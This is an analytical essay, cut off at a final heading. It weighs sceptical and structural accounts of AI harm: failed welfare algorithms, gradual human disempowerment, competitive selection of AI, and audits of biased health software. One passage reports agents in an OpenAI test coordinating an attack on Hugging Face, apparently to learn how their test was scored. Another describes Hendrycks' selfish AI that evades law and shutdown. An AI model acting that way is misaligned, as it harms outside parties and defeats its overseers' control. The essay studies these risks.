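Under concentrated power, how a weak group was treated would depend heavily on who ruled. A human ruler who disliked foreigners, for example, could use a list of nationalities for far worse purposes than checking childcare claims. He would also meet less resistance from inside the state. In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the Dutch benefits office, wrote a memo warning that the office had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, but the memo later reached parliament. Software doing her job would write such a memo only if somebody had designed it to, and a ruler could choose software without that design.

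On the other hand, a human ruler needs clean air and food, would probably keep at least some other people alive, and can change his mind. These protections are weak, but people who had lost all influence to machines with no concern for them might lack even those.

For some groups, though, the loss of human control might change very little. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it. A minority that the dictator persecutes has no influence to lose. It would still have no reason to expect kinder treatment from whatever replaced him, and could end up worse off, but its members might reasonably ask why they should want to preserve humanity's influence in its present form. The answer depends on how the people with influence have been using it, so Kulveit and colleagues cannot give one without addressing the question their footnote sets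 aside.

A loss that eventually reached everyone would probably reach some people first. Suppose a household needs to spend 40 units a year to live, and competition from AI for land and energy raises its costs by 30%, to 52. A household with an income of 200 would have to cut some other spending, while one with an income of 50 could no longer afford what it needs. An economist who looked only at average income might then see no crisis. The richer household might not see one either, and it would have far more influence over what the government did next.

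## How capable and autonomous must AI be for the harm to occur?

Some of the disputed harms don't require capable AI, while gradual disempowerment in its full form requires AI that can do almost everything people do. A person can doubt that a welfare agency's software works and still expect machines to run most factories one day. But people debating which fears are realistic often treat capability as a single quantity, so anyone who doubts one claim about AI seems to doubt them all. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention that some people dismiss ethics research as the work of "AI capability deniers", and consider this an oversimplification.

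### Three premises

The threat models rest on different combinations of three premises:

1. AI works as the people who sell or run it claim.
2. AI can replace people in nearly all roles, at a cost employers will pay.
3. AI acts without direction, taking important steps that nobody asked for.

A good translation program satisfies the first premise and comes nowhere near the other two. The table shows what each feared harm requires.

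| Feared harm | AI works as claimed | AI can replace people in nearly all roles | AI acts without direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency wrongly refuses benefits | No | No | No |
| Every employer's software rejects the same good applicant | No | No | No |
| Pricing programs keep prices high together | Well enough to adapt to rivals | No | Slightly |
| Many smaller disruptions end in collapse | In some areas | No | No |
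| A ruler no longer needs officials or soldiers | In those jobs | No | No |
| Humanity permanently loses influence as AI replaces people | Yes | Yes | No |
| A superintelligent machine seizes power | Very capable, but not obedient | Eventually, if it is to do without people | Yes |

The pricing programs are a borderline case because their owners ask for profit and never mention collusion. Gradual disempowerment has a "no" in the last column because the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe does not need any AI system to seek power. AI would still make many decisions, such as those about investments and suppliers, but only because companies had given it the authority.

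### Harm from AI that does not work

MIDAS, an automated system in Michigan, wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) open *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* with this case. They argue that journalists, policymakers and even critics of AI tend to assume that deployed systems work, and then debate whether using them is fair or safe.

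To challenge that assumption, they took a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, which journalists had helped to compile, and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. In each, somebody had presented the technology as AI or as driven by data, and the reported harm came from its failure. They sorted the failures into four groups:

- Some tasks are impossible, such as telling from a photograph of someone's face whether he is a criminal.
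- Engineers can design or build a system badly, or leave out safety features.
- A system can fail after deployment. Police in Las Vegas, for example, used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches.
- Companies can mislead their customers. ScaleFactor sold software that was supposed to replace accountants, but dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand.

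Idaho's formula for disability support is an example of bad engineering. In 2011, the state began building an algorithm that set limits on Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Some recipients reported sudden, drastic cuts, and when lawyers asked for an explanation, officials said the method was a trade secret. A lawsuit forced the state to disclose it. The designers had thrown out two-thirds of their historical records because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense, and built the formula on the rest. The people who reviewed appeals could not correct its mistakes because they believed they lacked both the authority and the expertise to question a result.

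British officials acted on similarly doubtful evidence when they investigated cheating in English tests for foreign students. The testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the exam for someone else, and classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office began cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to check the results. Experts later estimated the error rate at between 1% and 30%. If those figures describe the share of invalid verdicts that were wrong, the company wrongly accused between about 340 and 10,200 people. The software did not have to be accurate to cause this harm, because officials were willing to cancel visas based on a list of names.

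Raji and colleagues chose their cases because something had gone wrong, so the collection cannot show what proportion of AI systems fail. It is strong evidence, however, that an institution can ruin people's lives with software that barely works. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which covers far more capable systems, also counts functionality failures among the risks of general-purpose AI. It reprints a taxonomy of them and warns that some may appear only when people use a system in realistic conditions.

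Raji and colleagues also used their argument against the fear of losing control over AI, which they said assumes that the industry can get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective. They are right that a machine has to be competent to seize power, but it does not have to be obedient, and many safety researchers fear that developers will fail to make it so. A system can be unfit for its purpose because it is incompetent, like Idaho's formula, and this makes it less able to take over. It can also be unfit because it competently does something its makers did not want, and that failure is what makes it dangerous.

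### Slow diffusion and continued control

Arvind Narayanan, who proposed the study of algorithmic bureaucracies, and Sayash Kapoor take a different sceptical position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI may transform society as electricity did, but call it "normal" because they expect it to spread over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and to remain a tool that people control.

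Their reasoning depends on separating what AI can do from what organisations do with it. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and eventually organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. When electricity reached factories, owners first replaced their steam engines with electric ones and gained little. Large gains came some 40 years after Edison's first central power station, once owners had rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

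Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to figures that seem to show rapid adoption. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They had earlier surveyed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

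One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples fits this argument less well than they suggest. The health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the failure as a reason for institutions to be slow to adopt complex models. But according to Raji and colleagues, hundreds of hospitals were using the tool before outside researchers tested it, so caution came too late to slow its adoption. The old techniques in the survey had also spread widely, so the slow diffusion of advanced AI does little to protect people from crude systems.

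Narayanan and Kapoor predict that supervising AI will make up a growing share of human work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so does not seem particularly hard. They point out that someone could accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument, because the two hardly overlap. They also concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

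### A substitute for human cognition

Kulveit and colleagues think AI may become "a superior substitute for human cognition" across a broad range of activities. Their scenario already assumes that AI improves in small steps, so slow diffusion cannot refute this claim. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that a gradual start does not show AI will keep resembling earlier technologies. Factory owners eventually adopted electricity, though it took decades. A slow transition would give people more time to respond, which matters a great deal, but it could still end with machines doing nearly all the work.

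Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about what happens after AI takes over today's tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automated work becomes cheap and loses much of its value, so people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do, including some that do not exist now. They say human labour would still be needed even if AI one day did everything people do today. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that machines could learn the new tasks too. People would then keep an economic role only if they could find valuable work faster than AI could take it over, or if society insisted that people do certain jobs.

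Narayanan has since accepted much of the premise that AI can replace people. The abstract of his May 2026 talk, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work* (2026), calls the automation of most cognitive labour "worth taking seriously". In an interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan expects AI to do any task that someone can specify precisely enough. He thinks people will keep the work that nobody can specify in advance, such as deciding what to do next, because of unforeseen risks.

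His case study is software engineering. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at ICML, divides the job into three parts: deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering software that the engineer understands well enough to take responsibility for. AI has compressed only the middle part, which he estimates was perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and at no cost, an engineer could finish one and a half times as much work, far short of the tenfold increase some people expect. He compares engineers who work this way to crane operators, who let a machine do the heavy lifting but still control it.

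This calculation explains well why better coding tools have not made engineers unnecessary. It is a weaker guide to the future, because it assumes that AI will not learn to decide and deliver. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, also gives a reason to doubt that people would remain good supervisors. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, she says that people lose skills they no longer practise, and then depend on the machines to repair themselves. Someone who approves a program she could no longer write may not notice what is wrong with it, whereas a crane operator can see whether the load is swinging.

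### Tests from 2026

The evidence on capability has changed a great deal since Raji and colleagues published. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Its estimates rose from a few minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model tested in March 2026. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the best models may be well beyond that level.

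These results weaken any general claim that AI cannot do long and difficult work. They do not show that it can do such work unsupervised, because someone has to check the work of a model that succeeds only half the time. Narayanan reports that the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically over about two years, while his team's measures of reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks. If it completes the same 70 every time, a company can give it those tasks and leave the other 30 to its staff. If it might fail at any of the 100 without warning, someone has to check them all. Narayanan complains that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished these two cases.

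Adoption figures support him more clearly, though they are a crude measure. By the US Census Bureau's broader question, 22% of American firms used AI in July 2026. This figure counts a shop whose owner drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a bank that has automated its lending. It is hard to reconcile with an economy that already runs without people, but it would barely change if a few large employers or a police force began to delegate important decisions to AI. Even one of the essay's critics accepts that the economic effects so far look like those of a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor answer this critic in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where the dispute is about how useful AI is to people who want to attack computer networks or make biological weapons.

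An incident in July 2026 bears more closely on whether AI acts without direction. OpenAI was testing a large group of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of the findings by the company noze.

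In 2022, Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control "extremely premature" and said it was uncontroversial that such concerns were far from being realised. The attack makes that judgement look out of date. It also weakens the claim that controlling AI without aligning it is not particularly hard, since OpenAI has more expertise than almost any company that will use such agents. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot. About 500 agents did not join the attack, so a tester who followed only one of them might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

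Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate and that better ones would have worked. The incident doesn't show whether better ones would have worked, but it does show that a leading developer can get its safeguards badly wrong. It has little bearing on the rest of their argument. Breaking into a company's computers requires far less than running its business for a year, and unauthorised activity in a test doesn't prove that factories can run without people. The attack is also not evidence for gradual disempowerment in particular, because that process would work through machines doing the jobs people gave them. According to noze, METR concluded that the agents' apparent aim was to find out how the software that scored their test worked. People had set that test, and the agents didn't need a plan to rule anyone in order to carry out the attack.

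The objection that poor systems already harm people is as strong as it was in 2022. More capable models do not fix Idaho's records or give its reviewers the authority to overturn a result. They could make these harms worse if officials see the models' impressive test scores and assume that the software they have bought is reliable too.

### When delegation is enough

Many of these harms depend on an institution's decision to delegate, and on how little the people affected can do about it. A benefits agency may keep useless software for years because claimants cannot take their business elsewhere, whereas a company that bought it might lose money and cancel the contract. Raji and colleagues describe how the governor of Indiana persisted with a $1.4 billion contract for a welfare automation scheme that led to a 54% increase in denied applications.

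Inaccurate systems could also help a government escape the control of its citizens. In a country of a million people with 1,000 active dissidents, software that reads private messages might flag 900 of the dissidents and 5% of everyone else. Fewer than 2% of the nearly 51,000 people flagged would be dissidents, so an honest court would reject the list as evidence. But a ruler who did not mind punishing the innocent could still freeze the bank accounts of everyone on it. He would punish 90% of the active dissidents without the thousands of informers he would once have needed.

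Permanently disempowering all of humanity would require much more of AI. Machines would have to grow food, maintain power stations, make replacement parts for one another and deal with unforeseen breakdowns for as long as people remained out of power. If they were not reliable enough, an economy that had dismissed its human experts might collapse through the loss of skills that Mitchell warns about. That could be a catastrophe, but the survivors would not be living under a machine economy.

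Even a small amount of remaining human work could prevent a complete loss of influence. Suppose AI does 99 of every 100 jobs and people still do the last one, repairing the electricity grid. Those workers could halt the economy by going on strike, so humanity would keep some bargaining power. The other 99 of every 100 workers would have no bargaining power of their own and would have to hope that the repair workers went on strike for them.

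## Is the harm driven by competition or by concentrated power?

Structural-risk researchers mostly blame competition for the loss of human influence. They argue that companies and states that hand more to AI grow faster than the rest, so people can lose control even if nobody wants that. Writers on political economy, the study of how ownership, law and bargaining power decide who gains and who loses, blame concentrated power. In their view, a few companies own the technology and help write the rules under which it spreads. Either account can explain why a firm replaces its staff with AI, but they differ over why doing so is so profitable.

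### Selection without a planner

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a very general version of the competitive account. He takes three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin and argues that natural selection operates wherever all three hold:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
2. Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
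3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions requires genes, and Hendrycks gives web browsers as one example. Developers added tabs and pop-up blockers, users moved to the browsers that had them, and rivals copied the successful designs. Microsoft's Edge now runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. AI meets the conditions just as easily. Companies adapt models to different jobs, reuse old designs and data in new models, and imitate whatever sells.

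Hendrycks also claims that selection tends to favour selfish AI. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second system has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones, so it will do better whenever a profitable crime would go unnoticed. Or suppose an operator can switch off one system without disruption, while switching off another would stop the business for a week. The operator is more likely to keep the second system in the next round of budget cuts.

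The three conditions are easy to meet, and they don't by themselves show that selection will favour selfish AI. Breakfast cereals meet them too, since they vary, resemble last year's cereals and sell at different rates. Yet poisonous cereals don't take over the market, because inspectors remove them and customers stop buying them. Selection favours whatever traits the environment rewards, and Hendrycks lists usefulness and accuracy among the traits that help AI spread, along with deception and the pursuit of power. His conclusion therefore depends on the further premise that the environment will reward selfishness more than it punishes it.

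His evidence comes from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, a program from the 2010s, learned by playing against itself. It played better and could master other games, but people found its decisions harder to understand. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not expected. At each step, developers gave up some control in return for better performance. This is good evidence that competition can reduce transparency, but weaker evidence about selfishness, since a program that nobody fully understands may still do what its users want.

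### Thirty years of unequal growth

A modest growth advantage can eventually give firms that delegate their decisions to AI most of a market. In a hypothetical market, these firms grow by 10% a year, while firms that keep people in charge grow by 5%. The delegating firms start with 10 of the market's 100 units of sales. After 30 years, they sell about 174 units and the other firms sell about 389. The delegating firms' share has then risen from 10% to 31%, and it passes half in year 48.

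Nobody planned this, and no firm had to close. The firms that kept people in charge sell more than four times as much as they did at the start, and their owners might see nothing to worry about. In the production web story, by contrast, almost every firm that resists automation either gives in or goes out of business.

In any one year, the delegators' share *p* rises by:

*p*(1 − *p*) × (difference in growth rates) / (1 + average growth rate)

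The average weights each firm by its sales, so in the first year it is 5.5%. The share rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 / 1.055, or about 0.4 of a percentage point. This is a simple case of the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that Darwin's reasoning applies outside biology. The formula reflects Lewontin's conditions. The share stays the same if all the firms are alike, because *p* is then either 0 or 1, or if both groups grow at the same rate. The formula also assumes complete retention, meaning that every firm carries on as it did the year before.

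Real firms copy one another. If copying leads 2% of the remaining firms to switch to AI every year, the delegators' share after 30 years is about 73% instead of 31%. Competition can therefore change a market mainly by changing what firms do, without driving many of them out, so a count of bankruptcies would miss most of the effect.

In 2015, Allan Dafoe, who later helped introduce the idea of structural risk, made a similar argument about whole societies. He defended a limited form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and carries society along. In Kulveit and colleagues' summary, economic and military competition constrains what happens on a large scale, even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices for a time. For example, a king could keep relying on cavalry after his neighbours bought artillery, but perhaps not for long if they wanted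 to take his land.

Dafoe thought determinists and their critics could both be right, depending mainly on the scale at which they looked. A historian who studies one workshop will find people arguing over a machine and changing its design, but one who studies five centuries of warfare may find that the states that survived all ended up with guns.

Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI, arguing that decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people will "eventually be displaced" by those who do not. They also cite a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, which argues that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people. But displacement may be slow enough to leave a good deal of time to change the rules. In the invented market, firms that resisted still have 69% of sales after 30 years if none of them switches.

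### Where the growth gap comes from

The formula takes the difference in growth rates as given, while political economists ask who created that difference. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker argued that the AI advances of the previous decade owed more to data and computing power held by a few large technology companies than to new ideas. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation she co-founded, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the biggest companies have tilted the AI market in their own favour. If this is right, most firms that delegate to AI are renting it from one of a few owners, whose prices and terms partly determine how fast those firms grow.

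Corporate law may also widen the gap. Kulveit and colleagues discuss a 2021 paper by Leggett, published at the AI ethics conference AIES, which describes corporations as machines that enforce "a singleness of purpose". Leggett points out that US corporations have many of a person's legal rights, including political speech, but no human conscience to restrain them. He argues that where regulation is weak, the law can even oblige a corporation to harm people if its shareholders would gain.

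"Oblige" is too strong as a general rule, because courts often give directors wide discretion to decide what is good for the company. But the form of ownership can matter. Partners who work in the same office as their staff might accept 5% growth to keep their colleagues, while directors of a listed company who made the same choice could face angry shareholders or a takeover bid.

In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick takes an older example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Researchers at UC Davis, a public university, developed a mechanical tomato harvester in the 1950s. It was very productive, but only growers with plenty of capital could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and around 32,000 jobs disappeared.

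Selection explains the fall in the number of growers well, since those with the machine could outsell those without it. It doesn't explain why the university developed a machine that only large farms could buy. A cheaper design might have left more small growers in business, although engineers might not have been able to build one that worked as well. Winner argues that decisions about whether to develop a technology and how to design it are political, and that they become hard to reverse after others have invested in the result.

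Butterick represents plaintiffs in several lawsuits against AI companies, so he is hardly neutral, but his second example is still useful because it concerns a subsidy. In the twentieth century, American taxpayers paid for dams that gave western farmers cheap water. Congressmen from western states voted for the dams, and the agency that built them looked after those congressmen's constituents. A farm that prospers on this water is fitter than its rivals in Lewontin's sense, but only while the subsidy lasts.

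AI could have similar advantages. Suppose that four of the delegators' five extra percentage points of growth come from policy, such as taxes that fall on wages but not on software, and cheap electricity for data centres, while the fifth comes from AI doing the work better. If the government ended the favourable treatment, delegators would grow by 6% a year and their share after 30 years would be 13% instead of 31%. If the whole gap came from policy, ending that treatment would keep their share at 10%, because firms would compete as hard as before but competition would no longer favour the ones that delegated.

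The split between four points and one is invented, and the two accounts disagree largely about the real split. Rewriting tax law can change less of the gap if more of it comes from the technology.

Firms may also delegate before they know whether it helps. Butterick reports that a technology company laid off 40% of its staff in early 2026, that its chief executive attributed the decision to AI, and that its share price rose by nearly 25%. Investors may have liked the lower wage bill. But if they reward the announcement itself, managers have a reason to copy it whatever the software can do. If 2% of the remaining firms switched to AI each year, the delegators' share would rise from 10% to 51% in 30 years, even if all firms grew at the same rate. Delegation would then bring no advantage in the market for goods, so the cause would be what owners of capital believe and reward.

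Defenders of the competitive account can reply that governments compete too. A country that taxed software as heavily as wages might lose companies to its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their people, the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence. Laws that favour AI might then be a result of competition as well as a cause of unequal growth.

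This is a fair point about a small country, but it is weaker for a country with a market that companies depend on. States also still differ widely despite competing with each other. Jedlička notes that the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions and already regulate AI differently, and he expects AI to spread at different speeds in each. If competition strictly determined policy, their rules would probably be more alike.

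### Would people simply let it happen?

Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios neglect feedback that would reduce the danger. For example, layoffs might provoke a strike, the strike could produce rules on the use of AI, and the rules could lead to fewer layoffs. He blames this neglect on technological determinism. In his view, the scenarios treat technology as the main cause of change and society as something it acts on.

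Jedlička gives historical examples of people who organised against machines. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička thinks highly skilled workers may be better placed to organise than the victims of earlier automation. He also imagines a political divide between people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost their work or freedom because of it.

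People can react to a technology before it arrives. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life caused by people expecting a technological singularity, a threshold in AI development that many writers think would transform society. The reaction might stop AI from reaching that threshold, so a warning about disempowerment could prove false because people believed it.

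Resistance would change the invented market considerably. Suppose voters become alarmed when the delegators' share reaches 20% and pass a tax that makes both groups grow at the same rate. The share then stays at 20% from year 18, instead of rising to 31% by year 30 and later passing half. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first 17 years of growth would overestimate the later share.

However, most of this history shows only that people resist, not that they win. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and he gives no rule for predicting when resistance will succeed. He also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out.

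Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that people would be passive either. They consider whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and conclude that they might fail. Companies that profited from replacing people would spend some of their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion. Rules that limit AI would usually require people to give up something valuable, and the more they gave up, the more reason they would have to evade the rules. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, and think the limits would need international coordination. They still believe that people can intervene now, so they are not strict determinists.

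David Duvenaud, one of their co-authors, makes conflict part of the process. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he imagined a society in which 30% or 40% of people have a great deal of free time. States can tolerate disruptive protests today partly because most people have jobs and cannot block roads all day. He argued that a government that let all these people protest would collapse. Governments would restrict people's freedom because the protests were effective, and would no longer need to let them move about freely to get to work.

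Duvenaud also expects politicians to promise voters that people will stay in charge of AI, and then to break the promise because competition with other countries leaves them no effective way to slow automation. This answers the complaint that the scenario leaves out conflict, but he assumes how the conflict would end. A government facing millions of angry people might decide to slow automation, at least while it still relied on human soldiers.

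Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Dafoe has used the same image and added that military and economic competition pushes people through. Again, they differ partly in scale. A strike can keep a technology out of one industry or country for years, while Dafoe's claim is about what happens over a longer period if rivals adopt it.

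The reply to Jedlička also brings the two accounts closer together. Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance might fail because companies use their wealth to influence the state, which is a claim about concentrated power.

### Four tests from 2026

The competitive account predicts that a company that limits itself will fall behind or drop the limit unless its rivals match it. The political-economy account predicts that powerful companies will accept limits whose terms they control, and that governments will seldom impose any others. Events at the leading AI companies in 2026 roughly test both predictions.

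In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is very close to what the competitive account predicts. It also fits the concentrated-power account, because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise without asking the public.

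In August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. These pauses show that firms can hold back despite competition, but they were short, and a short pause slows a firm's growth only slightly. If a delegating firm in the invented market lost one month's growth every year, it would still grow by about 9% a year, well ahead of the firms that grow by 5%.

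In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. The competitive account explains both responses, because someone who feels trapped in a race has good reason to ask for a joint limit, and one reluctant rival can make such a limit hard to agree on. Concentrated power helps explain why the opinions of three executives mattered so much.

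Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A binding law would have given each company some assurance that its rivals could not skimp on safeguards. The political-economy account predicts that the government would settle for a voluntary accord, but fear of falling behind China could have led to the same decision. It is too early to tell whether companies will keep to the accord when doing so becomes expensive.

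None of the four events rules out either account. The February decision is the strongest evidence for competition, while the accord supports concentrated power somewhat more. Comparing countries with different AI policies would provide better evidence. If firms delegated to AI just as quickly where the law taxed it heavily as where it subsidised it, the advantage of delegating would probably come from the technology.

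### How the accounts fit together

Law and ownership help to set the growth gap, competition turns the gap into market share, and firms with a large share can use their money to influence the law. Suppose again that voters in the invented market are ready to pass a law equalising growth rates when the delegators' share reaches 20%. Suppose also that the delegators can block any such law once they have 25%. They reach 20% in year 18 and 25% in year 24, so voters have about six years to act.

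If the delegators grew by 6% instead of 10%, they would reach 20% only in year 86 and 25% in year 116, giving voters about 30 years. So removing subsidies could matter a great deal even if AI kept an advantage that no law could remove. When the delegators can protect themselves depends both on selection, which determines how quickly they approach that point, and on the distribution of power, which determines where the point is.

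The accounts are harder to reconcile on how many AI companies there should be. Hendrycks describes an optimistic future in which one company, OpenMind, discovers how to build human-level AI and supplies it to everyone at a reasonable price. Its researchers are trustworthy and power does not corrupt them, so nearly all AI is safe. He considers this future highly improbable, but it would solve the problem he describes, because with only one supplier there would be few alternatives to select among. For a critic of concentrated power, this future is itself the danger, because everyone would depend on the good character of a few people they could not remove.

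Breaking OpenMind into ten rivals would reduce each owner's power, but it would also create ten products for selection to act on and ten companies with a reason to hurry. Competition also does not necessarily disperse power. Hendrycks notes that Microsoft used its monopoly to protect Internet Explorer, which some websites required and users could not remove. Internet Explorer still lost, but to a browser owned by Google.

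## What counts as evidence of system-level harm?

Researchers have strong evidence that particular AI systems harm particular groups, but very little that AI is reducing the influence that people in general have over society. This is partly because few people claim that this loss of influence has gone far, and partly because it would be much harder to detect. An auditor can compare a model's scores with patients' medical records, but there is no record of how much say people have in their society's direction. Structural-risk researchers therefore rely mainly on scenarios and formal models. Sociotechnical critics prefer audits and fieldwork, which have revealed serious harm but are poorly suited to detecting a slow change across a whole country.

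### An audit with access to the inside

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so hospitals buy software to identify the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients with the top 3% of risk scores qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

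At the score needed to qualify automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated removing this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

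Most auditors of commercial software see only its outputs. Obermeyer and colleagues could also see its inputs and what it was trained to predict, so they could find the cause of the harm. As in Kroll and colleagues' healthcare example, the software predicted spending instead of need. Its cost predictions were about as accurate for Black patients as for white patients, so an auditor who checked only those would have approved it. But the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

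The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients nationwide and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company changed the software to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The finding is unusually secure because companies rarely replicate findings against their own products.

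The audit did not follow the patients who missed out, so it gives no estimate of how many became sicker or died. It is also unclear how far it counts as evidence of system-level harm. One company could remove most of the measured disparity by changing one product, so most of the harm fails Shah and colleagues' test for structural risk. But a review of ten leading products had judged them all by how well they predicted cost, so the fault was probably common to the industry. Changing the product also did not address the lower spending on Black patients that had biased the old version.

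Ecosystem-level studies extend this kind of audit to several systems at once. To count mistakes, they still need a correct answer for each person, such as a biopsy result, and nobody has one for how much influence a citizen should have.

### What people do with a score

Obermeyer and colleagues also checked whether doctors corrected the software's bias. Of the patients who actually joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing the ones with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9%. The researchers concluded that doctors had corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% is well within chance, so they may have corrected none of it. The figures don't show why doctors corrected so little. They might have trusted the score or never had time to open the file.

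Fieldwork can answer that kind of question. In *Algorithms in practice*, Christin (2017) compared web newsrooms with criminal courts using ethnography, the close study of people in their everyday surroundings. Although the two workplaces have little in common, she found that journalists and legal professionals treated algorithms in surprisingly similar ways. In both, there was a gap between what the tools were supposed to do and what people did with them. Staff dragged their feet, gamed the tools or openly criticised them. For instance, a court officer might adjust her answers until the program produced the score she already thought was right. Christin told Stanford News (2017) that technology changes things, "but perhaps not always as much as we think".

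A study like this can show that a tool's official purpose is a poor guide to its effects, but not how many courts ignore their scores or whether the staff still ignored them five years later.

Christin's finding also matters for gradual disempowerment, though it doesn't clearly favour either side. Foot-dragging slows the spread of AI, which supports those who doubt that institutions will readily hand over decisions. But a journalist can ignore the software only while the newspaper employs her. If her editor replaced her with AI, her resistance would disappear too, and this is the loss Kulveit and colleagues fear. Ethnographers have mostly studied tools that advise people. To test the disempowerment argument, they would have to study the same workplace before and after most of its staff had gone.

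### Signs of disempowerment in conversations

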